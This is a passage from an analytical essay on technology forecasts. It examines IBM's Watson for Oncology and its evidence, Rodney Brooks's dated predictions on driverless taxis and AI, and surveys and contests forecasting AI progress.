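IBM argued that doctors needed Watson because they had too much to read. In Davos, Rometty said that 8,000 new papers appeared each day and that medical data doubled every 60 days. Her colleague Latts (2016), in *The Age of Big Data and the Power of Watson*, told European regulators that a doctor would need about 29 hours each working day to keep up. This is a good argument for a machine that turns the literature into advice, but Watson for Oncology's advice did not come from the literature.

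According to Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*, while IBM was advertising its plans for health care, finance and law, the scientist who led its *Jeopardy!* project urged colleagues to be careful about what they promised.

### How Watson for Oncology worked

IBM signed its agreement with Memorial Sloan Kettering in 2012. The hospital's doctors supplied the medical judgement and IBM's engineers turned it into software. The process had these steps:

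1. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors and the engineers made up patients, which IBM called "synthetic" cases. Each had a set of features, such as age, stage of disease and earlier treatment.
2. The doctors decided which treatments they would recommend for each invented patient, which they would accept as alternatives, and which they would advise against.
3. The engineers trained Watson on these cases, so that it would give similar answers for similar patients.
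4. At a hospital that bought the program, staff entered a real patient's features and clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson".
5. Watson listed the treatments in three colours: green for recommended, orange for alternatives and red for not recommended.
6. It then searched the medical literature, some of which the New York doctors had selected, for studies to display beside each treatment.

The ranking came from the training, and the literature search only supplied background. Watson did not use past patients' records to compare how long people lived on each drug.

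Reporters from STAT watched a training session on bladder cancer in which three oncologists and five IBM engineers had to decide what Watson should recommend when the cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation oncologist, Marisa Kollmeier, said that the group did not have randomized trials to support every decision, so it could not be sure that a treatment should be marked green, meaning recommended. The doctors still chose a colour, because the program needed one for each treatment.

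Watson had few training cases. In a July 2017 presentation, a senior IBM doctor put the number at 635 for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, according to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). Describing patients by only eight yes-or-no features would give 256 possible kinds of patient, so 106 cases could not cover even half of them, and real cancer patients differ in many more ways.

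Memorial Sloan Kettering invented cases because cancer treatment changes quickly. The developers had used real patients' records in 2014, but old records show what doctors did before the newest drugs. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, told STAT that a single conference presentation had changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week. Invented cases can include a new treatment at once, but they can't show whether patients do better on it.

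IBM described the training differently. On a web page dated February 2017, it wrote that the program compared patients with "thousands of historical cases". In 2018 John Kelly, the senior vice president responsible for Watson, said the program had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's data on past patients and their outcomes. As a result, some customers misunderstood the product. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told his patients that they were getting a "worldwide consultation", but the opinion came from a few doctors in New York.

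Watson ranked treatments separately from its literature search, which probably explains a complaint from Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea. Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a kind of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Kang normally kept taxanes for patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes, and the study Watson displayed in support was about those patients. He could not find out why Watson had recommended the drug.

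Andrew Seidman, one of the New York trainers, defended what he called a "very unapologetic bias". He thought the judgement of doctors who have treated thousands of patients was the next best thing to a randomized trial, and that a doctor elsewhere who rarely sees a certain cancer should be able to use it. That is a sensible aim for a product, but it is much less than discovering "new approaches" to treatment, as an IBM sales representative promised.

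### The MD Anderson project and the audit

MD Anderson's program, the Oncology Expert Advisor, was a separate system. The Houston hospital began work on it with IBM in 2012, paid for it, and would apparently have owned the result. People often confuse the two systems and attribute the unsafe recommendations that STAT reported to the $62 million Houston project, but those recommendations came from the New York product.

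Auditors from the University of Texas System, to which MD Anderson belongs, reviewed the Houston project in autumn 2016 and published their findings on 31 January 2017. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) puts the cost at $62.1 million. Forbes reported that $39.2 million went to IBM and $21.2 million to the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers for a business plan, according to a passage reprinted in Best Practice AI's *MD Anderson Cancer Center project developing automated cancer treatment recommendation system*.

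The project began with one type of leukaemia, moved to another and then to lung cancer. MD Anderson planned pilots at two other hospitals but never held them. IBM withdrew its support in September 2016, and the auditors stated that doctors should not use the system to treat patients. The hospital had meanwhile installed new medical records software, and nobody had updated the adviser to work with it, according to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*.

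The audit is weaker evidence about AI than its reputation suggests. It was a "Special Review of Procurement Procedures", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. The auditors examined contracts and invoices, and said they were giving no opinion on the system's scientific basis or how well it worked. They found that Lynda Chin, who led the project, had signed contracts without authority and approved payment for services the hospital had not received.

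Chin rejected most of this in Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. She said one signature had been a genuine mistake, but the contractors had delivered their work, which differed from an 18-month-old contract because research projects change. She called the system a technical success. The hospital's president, Ron DePinho, said he had put the project on hold to prepare a better commercial plan. He is married to Chin, so his support carries little weight as an independent judgement.

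IBM also called the project a success. Its spokesperson told Forbes that the system's recommendations agreed with experts 90 percent of the time, and that MD Anderson could probably have put it into use. The quoted statement did not give the number of cases or identify the experts. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures agreement with doctors, the same measure IBM relied on for its New York product.

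Chin described two main obstacles. The first was getting Watson to read medical records, in which every doctor abbreviates, phrases things and makes mistakes differently. This proved "a lot harder than anyone thought", she told STAT. The second, which she called a "showstopper", was a shortage of patient data. To find out which treatment suits which kind of patient, a program needs records of many similar patients who received different treatments, and Watson had no network of hospitals to supply them. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients, she said, "is still not a very big number".

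A rough calculation supports her. Suppose that five features of a patient matter, and that each has three possible values. That makes 3⁵ = 243 kinds of patient, or about 41 people of each kind out of 10,000. If doctors had given them three different treatments, each treatment would have about 14 patients. A researcher needs nearly 400 patients on each treatment to reliably detect that one raises survival from 50 to 60 percent. The hospital would have needed almost thirty times as many patients, even before accounting for doctors giving different drugs to sicker patients.

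### Agreement with doctors, by country and cancer

Most of the published research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of past or current patients for whom the system recommended the treatment that the hospital's doctors chose.

The best-known study comes from Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson with the hospital's tumour board, a panel of specialists that discusses difficult cases. At a conference in 2017, Manipal presented results for lung, colon and rectal cancer, and Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand also presented results. In South Korea, *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology* (Lee and colleagues, 2018) covered colon cancer, and *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology among Patients with Advanced Gastric Cancer*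 (Choi and colleagues, 2019) covered stomach cancer. *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice for Patients with Cancer in China* (Zhou and colleagues, 2019) covered seven cancers. The Danish figure comes from a Copenhagen hospital that never published its study.

| Country | Cancer | Patients | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Breast | 638 | 73%, then 93% after a second review |
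| India | Lung | 112 | 96% |
| India | Colon | 126 | 81% |
| India | Rectal | 124 | 93% |
| Thailand | Four types | 211 | 83% |
| South Korea | Colon | 656 | 49% green only, 66% green or orange |
| South Korea | Advanced stomach | 65 | 42% green only, 88% green or orange |
| China | Seven types | 362 | From 12% (stomach) to 96% (ovarian) |
| Denmark | Not reported | Not reported | About 33% |

High concordance mostly shows that a hospital already treats patients as Memorial Sloan Kettering does, so much of the spread has nothing to do with whether Watson was right. Doctors in East Asia treat stomach cancer differently from doctors in New York, and Bumrungrad set up its copy of Watson to use the Japanese guidelines for that disease. Korean researchers found that their national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer. Doctors in Copenhagen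 complained that Watson gave too much weight to American studies, and their hospital did not buy it.

Agreement rates depend on the counting rules as much as on the country. Most studies counted a match if Watson listed the doctors' choice as either recommended (green) or an acceptable alternative (orange). In the Korean stomach cancer study, this rule more than doubled the rate from 42 percent. That study had only 65 patients, so the margin of error on the 42 percent is about 12 points either way.

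The breast cancer study in India shows another way the agreement rate can rise. Some of the tumour board's original decisions dated from 2014, while Watson gave its answers in 2016, when new drugs and guidelines were available. The researchers therefore asked the board to look again at the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson, without telling the doctors which recommendations were Watson's. This was reasonable because some of the old decisions were out of date. But because the board reviewed only the disagreements, the rate could rise but not fall, and it rose by 20 percentage points.

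Even a perfect concordance study could not show that Watson helps patients. When Watson and the doctor agree, the patient gets the same treatment as before. The program can change something only in the remaining cases. Let c be the concordance, w the share of disagreements in which Watson's choice is better and d the share in which the doctor's is. If doctors always gave way to Watson, then:

change in the share of patients on the better treatment = (1 − c) × (w − d)

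If Watson and the doctors agreed in 93 percent of cases, and Watson's choice was better in 60 percent of the disagreements and worse in 40 percent, following Watson would produce a net gain for 1.4 patients in every hundred (0.07 × 0.2). With the Danish concordance of 33 percent, the net gain would be 13 in every hundred. If the doctors were right in 60 percent of the disagreements instead, these gains would become losses of the same size. Concordance doesn't measure whose choice is better when they disagree. To learn that, researchers have to follow patients and record how long they live and how ill the treatment makes them.

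S. P. Somashekhar, who led the Indian research, made a different argument for the program. He said that a tumour board of 20 doctors spends a week studying its cases and an hour discussing them, and that for every case it discusses, it has no time for five others. If Watson reaches the board's answer in seconds, he argued, patients in those five cases benefit. This would be an advantage if Watson came closer to the board than the patient's own doctor does. The concordance studies didn't test this, because they compared Watson with the board but didn't include doctors working alone.

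UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia's capital may have had the most to gain from Watson, because it had no cancer specialists. According to Scientific American, its general doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time. That agreement is not evidence that the advice was good, since the doctors were following it. A study there could have compared their patients with earlier ones, or with those at a similar hospital.

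### STAT's second investigation

Andrew Norden, a cancer doctor and the deputy chief health officer of Watson Health, frankly described these problems in two presentations in June and July 2017. The slides went to Watson Health's management. STAT obtained parts of them and reported on them on 25 July 2018.

Norden listed "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding. Norden also wrote that nobody had consulted a statistician about the number of training cases, and that the New York doctors' advice sometimes departed from the national treatment guidelines. A doctor at the hospital in Jupiter, Florida, had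 told IBM that the hospital bought the product "for marketing" and could not use it for most cases.

Norden wrote in his slides that the design of the concordance studies "makes negative findings unlikely". He thought that sophisticated customers would ask for proof that Watson saved money or improved care, and that the system as it stood was unlikely to do either. He also advised IBM against running a rigorous study at that point, writing that it could be "embarrassing at best" and might badly damage the business.

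A few weeks later Norden, who had just left the company, defended the lack of trials to STAT's reporters. He said nobody had ever run a randomized trial of parachutes because their value was obvious. Doctors use this comparison for treatments whose effect is too large to miss, but Watson's effect was so uncertain that Norden had expected a trial to go badly.

IBM replied that it had improved the program continuously, with 11 software releases in the preceding year that added, among other things, national guidelines for several cancers. Healthcare Dive also quotes IBM's figure of 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that the man with bleeding was part of IBM's testing and not a real patient, and that the treating doctor always makes the decision. STAT found no mention in the slides of harm to patients.

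Both replies have some merit. Software testing is meant to turn up wrong answers. Selanikio, in *The Shaming of Watson*, argued that the program was solving problems and improving every year, and that critics had been too quick to call it a failure. But neither reply addresses the most damaging part of the slides, in which a senior IBM doctor wrote that the evidence the company showed its customers was almost certain to be favorable. In June 2017, Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, was still telling STAT that doctors would revolt if she took the program away.

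IBM sold Watson for Oncology on five continents before anyone had shown that its advice improved on what doctors already did. Radiology software, by contrast, did well in tests first and then spread slowly through hospitals.

### Two other Watson products

IBM sold other cancer programs under the Watson name, and some had better evidence. In her February 2017 speech, Rometty cited about 1,000 cases from the University of North Carolina (HealthTech, 2017). IBM and the university's doctors had used Watson for Genomics, which searches the literature for drugs and trials that match the mutations in a patient's tumour. In 323 of 1,018 patients (32 percent), it found a potentially useful mutation that the hospital's experts had missed. It took less than three minutes per case.

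This is closer to what IBM had promised, because the program did process more material than the doctors could read. Many of the new findings came from clinical trials that had recently opened, which a busy panel could easily overlook. But most of the findings only made the patient eligible for a drug trial, and the study did not measure whether patients lived longer.

Another product matched patients to clinical trials. According to IBM, in a test with 90 patients it cut the time needed to check who was eligible from 110 minutes to 24. One of IBM's partners in the test was Novartis, a drug company that needed patients for its trials. Both programs had the narrow task of searching and sorting text, and a person could check the results.

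### The sale of Watson Health

IBM had built its health business largely by buying companies. Rometty put the cost at about $4 billion in a speech reported in Healthcare Innovation's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*. The largest purchase, Truven, cost $2.6 billion and brought the records of about 100 million patients. Watson Health employed about 7,000 people at its peak, and IBM expected health care to become a $200 billion market.

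IBM began to retreat before the sale, laying off Watson Health staff and scaling back part of its hospital business in 2018. By July 2021, Lohr reported, the company had settled on a more modest role for Watson, which was by then mostly software for routine business tasks such as answering customers' questions.

On 21 January 2022 IBM announced that it was selling Watson Health's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. Neither side published the price, but press reports put it at a little over $1 billion, roughly a quarter of what IBM had spent on acquisitions for Watson Health. The sale closed that summer and the new owner renamed the business Merative. The main assets were databases of insurance claims, a drug reference service and software for storing medical images. Cancer advice was not among them, so the price reflects the value of health data more than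 the value of Watson's recommendations.

Watson did not transform cancer care between 2013 and 2022. IBM seldom gave dates for its promises, though, so few of them count as failed forecasts in the strict sense. The clearest case is the claim made at Davos about the causes of cancer, which was not fulfilled within its eleven-month deadline.

### Whether the promise is arriving late

Language models can read a doctor's untidy notes, which removes the first of Chin's obstacles. The largest study of one in ordinary care took place in 2025 at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool based on an OpenAI model. The tool checked the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Independent doctors then rated a sample of the records and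 found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. When asked later, 3.8 percent of patients in the group with the tool said they felt no better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI helped run the study, which, like most of the research on Watson, had an interested party among its authors.

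A smaller trial did measure patients' health. Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders to four weeks with a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by 51 percent on average among those who used it, far more than on the waiting list. But people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which tends to make any treatment look better by comparison, and staff watched the conversations and sometimes had to step in. A model that does well on tests may also fail to help the people who use it. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. The models alone named a relevant condition in about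 95 percent of cases, but people who consulted them did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever they normally would.

These systems have some things in common with Watson. The Nairobi tool also sorts advice by colour and leaves the decision to the clinician, and Therabot's developers trained it partly on invented conversations between therapists and patients. The main difference is that researchers compared people who had the tool with people who did not, which IBM never did for Watson for Oncology. The three studies are evidence that the modest promise, a program that catches a doctor's mistakes, is being met late. None of them concerned cancer treatment, so they have no bearing on Rometty's larger promise. Chin's second obstacle also remains, because a language model can read patient records quickly but cannot increase the number of patients to learn from.

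## What cautious forecasters said in the same years

People who doubted the promises about cars, radiologists and Watson deserve credit only if they made dated predictions at the time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks did so on 1 January 2018, when he published 43 forecasts about cars, AI and spaceflight in *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018). He promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. Brooks had directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.

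### "No earlier than" and "by"

Brooks used three kinds of date:

- NET ("no earlier than"): "NET 2022" is right if the event has not happened by the end of 2021.
- BY: "BY 2031" is right if the event has happened by the end of 2031.
- NIML ("not in my lifetime"): the event will not happen before 2050, when he turns 95.

An NET ("no earlier than") forecast predicts that an event will not happen before a stated year. It can be wrong only by being too cautious, because it stays right even if the event never happens. Of the 18 entries about cars, 17 have no BY date, the year by which an event is predicted to happen, so the list could hardly show that Brooks was too hopeful.

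Rodney Brooks predicted that the first freeway lane reserved for driverless cars would open no earlier than (NET) 2021. None opened, because nobody was trying to build one, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* he questioned whether he deserved credit for the prediction. He marked it as too optimistic. He also gave no probabilities, so "NET 2032" could mean that he was 60 percent sure or 99 percent sure.

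Brooks based his dates on a rule of thumb. He put a technology very far off if nobody had shown it working even in a laboratory, and a long way off if only prototypes existed. He thought it might come soon if companies already used versions of it at scale and only had to improve them. He then allowed for slow adoption, which he thought people, himself included, underestimate. His example was IPv6, an internet addressing system that engineers defined in 1996. By his own method, he would have predicted that everyone would be using it by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried between 2 and 20 percent of traffic, depending on the type.

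### The driverless-taxi entries

The table gives the four taxi predictions that can be checked so far. A fifth, for service on every street in Greenwich Village and in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, has a date of 2035.

| Forecast for the United States | Date | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | NET 2022 | Cruise began charging in San Francisco in June 2022 | Held |
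| Such services in 10 major cities, over wider areas | NET 2025 | Waymo was in 3 cities at the end of 2024 and 10 in March 2026 | Held |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | NET 2028 | Waymo was in about 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026 | Almost certain to hold |
| A service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited area | NET 2032 | Waymo offered this in San Francisco in 2024 | About eight years too slow |

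Brooks's posts give different dates for the first entry. The original post and his reviews of January 2020 and January 2021 give "no earlier than" (NET) 2022, while the January 2022 review and later ones give NET 2021. Yet Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, wrote that he had not changed the text of those columns since 2018.

The change did not help him, because the entry was correct with either date when he declared it correct on 1 January 2022, and "no earlier than 2021" is the easier forecast to get right. He probably made a copying mistake. The original date was also more impressive, since Cruise began charging less than six months after it.

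Waymo's public service in Chandler, which began in 2020, did not refute Brooks's forecast, because the forecast specified a major city. Brooks had already said he did not count Chandler, which was only the 84th largest city in the country.

The forecast about 50 cities isn't due until the end of 2027, but Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, called it correct eighteen months early. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026, so it would have had to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. Waymo has done better than he expected, and one metropolitan area can contain several of the 100 biggest cities, such as Phoenix and Chandler. Even so, Waymo would have to add far more cities in 2027 than in any year so far.

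### The forecast that Waymo overtook

Brooks did not expect driverless cars to let passengers choose any pick-up point, "what Uber, Lyft, and conventional taxi services can do today", before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He did not concede the point, but added a category to his scorecard, "hemming and hawing", for events that look like what he had said would take longer but are not what companies had promised.

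His defence is that in 2018 a self-driving car meant one that drove without human help, whereas people help Waymo's cars. Remote staff advise them, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. He cares about this help because driverless taxis were supposed to be cheap with no driver to pay, and paying helpers adds back some of that cost.

The cost of remote help depends on how often the cars need it. Brooks (2025), in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, cited reports that remote staff sent advice every one to two miles. California's figure for the summer of 2026 is one stop for help every 206 miles. It counts only stops, so it may leave out advice given to moving cars, and the service has had time to improve. Still, the rates differ by a factor of at least 100, which weakens his argument about cost.

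The main objection is that Brooks's original post does not mention remote staff and that he changed the criterion after the event. His posts show several changes, in both directions.

| Date | What Brooks counted as driverless |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | No mention of remote staff; the test is a "viable sustainable" business |
| January 2019 | Nobody driving in the car, "or even operating it remotely" |
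| January 2021 | Waymo's public service in Chandler does not count, because it has "remote overseers" |
| January 2023 | Cruise's service in San Francisco is "truly driverless" |
| January 2024 | Cruise's service was not driverless after all, because staff intervened a few percent of the time |
| Mid-2026 | Remote staff are acceptable for the forecast about 50 cities |

Rodney Brooks wrote his comment in January 2019, before anyone ran a public service without drivers, so he did not invent the condition about remote operation in 2024 to discount Waymo's service. But operating a car remotely means driving it, and Waymo's staff only advise. The stricter reading, which also rules out remote advice, appears in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, he described three rides he had taken with Cruise and did not apply the stricter reading to them.

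In 2026 he relaxed the rule for the 50 cities, which was fair to his critics because it made his forecast harder to get right. Under the same rule, though, he would have to mark the forecast for 2032 wrong.

Brooks has a better defence in the original post, where he wrote that the true test would be whether the owners of driverless taxis were "actually making money". Waymo has not shown that it is profitable. Brooks put its revenue at about $350 million a year at the end of 2025, after it had raised $5.6 billion to expand. But his entry compares the service with Uber and Lyft, and he noted in 2021 that the ride-hailing companies were still losing money, so a service could match theirs without being profitable.

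As a regular passenger, he also complains that Waymo decides where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door. This is a real limitation, but in his forecasts he distinguished between letting passengers choose where they are picked up and dropped off and using marked, reserved stops "like bus stops". Waymo is much closer to the first. The forecast was wrong if a driverless service can use remote advice, as definitions usually allow.

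Brooks erred because he expected driverless taxis to arrive in stages, using fixed stops at first and going anywhere ten years later. In a 2018 interview, Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, he said that cities would begin by setting aside special areas for driverless cars. Waymo skipped that stage and put its cars on ordinary streets among human drivers. Brooks was right, however, that the service would spread slowly from city to city.

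### His entries on conversation and the "next big thing"

Brooks's list also includes a program that can hold a conversation, keep track of long-term context and avoid slipping into "recognizable and repeated patterns". He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month before the earliest date he gave for a demonstration.

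ChatGPT met at most half of the description. It could talk about almost anything without the canned replies of earlier chatbots, and in January 2024 Brooks agreed that it had met that part. But at launch it could use only about the last 3,000 words of a conversation, and it remembered nothing between conversations. Few people would call that long-term context, so the forecast held, but Brooks would have missed by a month if he had asked only for fluent conversation.

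OpenAI began to give ChatGPT a memory of past conversations in 2024 and extended it in 2025, the year Brooks had predicted for deployed systems. He could have counted this as a correct prediction, but in January 2026 he wrote that he had been too optimistic, because a real solution would need something like a memory of events and a model that keeps updating itself. He judged his own prediction as strictly as he had judged Waymo.

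In 2018, Rodney Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027, and that researchers would already have published its main ideas. He now scores himself generously on this prediction, counting large language models because they became famous in 2023 and rest on a 2017 paper. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models.

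But language models are a form of deep learning. In January 2022 he had called all the candidates derivatives of deep learning, including the transformer, the network design behind these models. He wrote then that if nothing else came along he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade", but two years later he gave himself a good grade.

His opinions at the time are better evidence of what he expected than the scorecard. In January 2021 he listed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, among the "overhyped stupidities". In January 2022, eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he wrote that there was something going on with such models, "but nothing as astounding or important as people imagine".

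The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes him warning that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". None had come by the autumn of 2026, but he had said only that one might, so this counts against his judgement more than against his forecasting record.

### Other cautious statements on driving

In May 2019, Brooks wrote in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that scepticism about driverless cars was becoming "the common wisdom". Earlier forecasts are more useful because doubt was still unusual when they were made.

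Chris Urmson, who still ran Google's car project, told an audience at South by Southwest in March 2016 that people read estimates of three years and of thirty for the arrival of self-driving cars, and that the truth was a bit of both. He meant that the cars would reach places with good weather and easy roads first and others much later. This fits what followed well, since Waymo began in the Phoenix suburbs and in 2026 was still expanding through mostly warm cities. But his forecast is hard to score because he did not say what should exist by which year.

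Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, said at the CES technology show in January 2017 that nobody in the car or computer industries was close to Level 5 automation. He thought several manufacturers would probably have Level 4 vehicles in specific locations within a decade.

Both parts of Pratt's forecast proved correct. Nobody sells a Level 5 car, and by 2026 Waymo, Zoox, Baidu and others were running Level 4 cars in particular cities. Pratt made the forecast five months after Ford promised a high-volume Level 4 car for 2021. His employer also sold cars, so commercial interest does not fully explain who was too optimistic. The difference was that Pratt specified the level of automation and stated the limits first.

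Peter Stone and a panel of other researchers wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016 for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The panel was cautious in general and saw no race of superhuman robots on the horizon, but it was not cautious about cars, and wrote that autonomous transportation would "soon be commonplace". Ten years later, most Americans live in places with no driverless taxis.

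The panel did better on radiology. In the year that Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, it wrote that radiology would probably not be fully automated within fifteen years, but that software would start to sort images or act as a second check. The forecast runs until 2031 and has been right so far. The Swedish and German breast-screening studies used software for such sorting and checking.

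Sceptics of Watson left less of a record. Brooks recalled in 2025 that after Watson's *Jeopardy!* win in 2011, doctors and health executives asked him about the future of medicine, and he told them it would stay much the same. He was right, but an account published so long afterwards cannot count as a forecast.

### The 2016 survey of researchers

The largest set of dated forecasts from these years comes from a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had presented papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 percent) replied. People with strong views may have been more likely to answer, but the sample is still far broader than any list of famous names.

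Each respondent considered a few of 32 tasks and estimated when each would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-equipped laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. They gave either the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of this, or the chance of it by certain years. For occupations such as truck driving, the question was when machines could do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. The questions were therefore about what machines could do, not when companies would use them.

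The table gives the median year for a 50 percent chance.

| Milestone | Median forecast | State in late 2026 | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | About 2022 | Robots can fold clothes, but more slowly | Too early |
| Translate as well as an amateur who knows both languages | 2024 | Language models reached this for major languages by about 2023 | About right |
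| Write simple programs in the Python language | About 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did so in 2021 | About three years too late |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | ChatGPT did so by early 2023 | About three years too late |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | A few trucks run on fixed routes | Probably too early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students | About 2050 | AI systems reached this level in 2025 | About 25 years too late |

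The essay milestone also required work that would get past plagiarism detectors, which ChatGPT's essays generally did because the text was new. In a 2023 study by Steffen Herbold and colleagues, teachers who didn't know who had written the essays gave ChatGPT higher marks than school students. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, a score few human entrants come close to.

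By contrast, trucks seem unlikely to meet the survey's standard by the end of 2027, since machines would have to do the job better and more cheaply than human drivers. In 2025 the company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request.

If the researchers had been perfectly calibrated, about half of the events would have come before their median years and half after, so the essay result alone doesn't show that they forecast badly. It is more telling that the early arrivals all involve text, code or mathematics, while the late ones involve moving objects in the physical world. The researchers were still much more careful than the companies. They gave AI an even chance of driving trucks by 2027, eight years after GM's planned date for running fleets of robotaxis.

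The researchers' longer forecasts also depended heavily on the wording of the question. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but they gave the same chance that machines could do every occupation within 122 years. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two questions are nearly the same, and neither answer can be a settled opinion.

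Grace repeated the survey with larger groups. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. They gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better than people by 2047, 13 years sooner than the 2060 estimate in the survey a year earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The researchers would have had much less reason to change their forecast if they had foreseen that kind of progress in 2022.

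### Which cautious forecasts held

The cautious forecasts that held were mainly about deployment. They include Brooks's dates for the first driverless taxis and for ten cities, and Pratt's statement that Level 5 was far away. Brooks's forecast about 50 cities and the Stanford panel's about radiology look likely to hold. The main exception is Brooks's date for taxis with free choice of pick-up point. Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people go wrong when they jump between the speed of research and the speed of deployment. That explains the failed promises about cars well, but Brooks himself misjudged research when he dismissed GPT-3.

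The forecasts that underestimated progress were mostly about what software could do with language, code and mathematics. On these subjects, the researchers who worked on the technology did no better than the sceptic, and their forecast for the Putnam mathematics competition was about 25 years too late.

The length of the forecast may also have mattered, though with only four forecasts from one person, this could be a coincidence. Brooks's taxi forecasts of no change until 2022, 2025 and 2028 covered four, seven and ten years. The first two were right, and the third very probably will be. The forecast that failed covered fourteen years. Each extra year gives unexpected developments more time to happen, so a forecaster who says "not by 2032" takes a much larger risk than one who says "not by 2022".

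## Language models: forecasts that were too low

Rodney Brooks dismissed GPT-3 without predicting what later models would score on any test. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at Berkeley, began collecting such predictions from experienced forecasters who, unlike the companies promoting self-driving cars and Watson, had no product to sell. He asked them to predict scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four years and offered prizes for accuracy.

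### The 2021 contest

The contest ran on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate forecasts, and the foundation Open Philanthropy funded it. Entrants predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks tested language models and two tested programs that interpret images or video:

- In MATH, the set of high-school competition problems, the program has to work out the answer itself, with no list to choose from.
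- MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, from high-school to professional level. Guessing gives a score of about 25 percent.
- Something Something v2 consists of short video clips, and the program has to recognise the action in each.
- Adversarial CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs that an attacker has altered very slightly to make the program mislabel them. It measures robustness to deliberate tampering.

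Two more questions were about how much computing power different countries and organisations would use. Each of the six questions had $5,000 in prizes over four years. With 60 to 70 entrants, this came to about $20 per person for each benchmark and year. Entrants assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores, and the payment rule rewarded them for stating their real beliefs. The forecasts therefore show how unlikely entrants considered the actual results, as well as how far off their best guesses were.

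The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent in 2022, 21 in 2023, 31 in 2024 and 52 in 2025, which meant multiplying the score by 1.5 to 1.8 every year. Some well-informed people thought this forecast was too steep. Steinhardt, whose own group had created the benchmark, wrote that it "still just seems wild to me". Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good record, entered the contest and predicted slower progress than the other entrants on all four benchmarks.

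### What happened by June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
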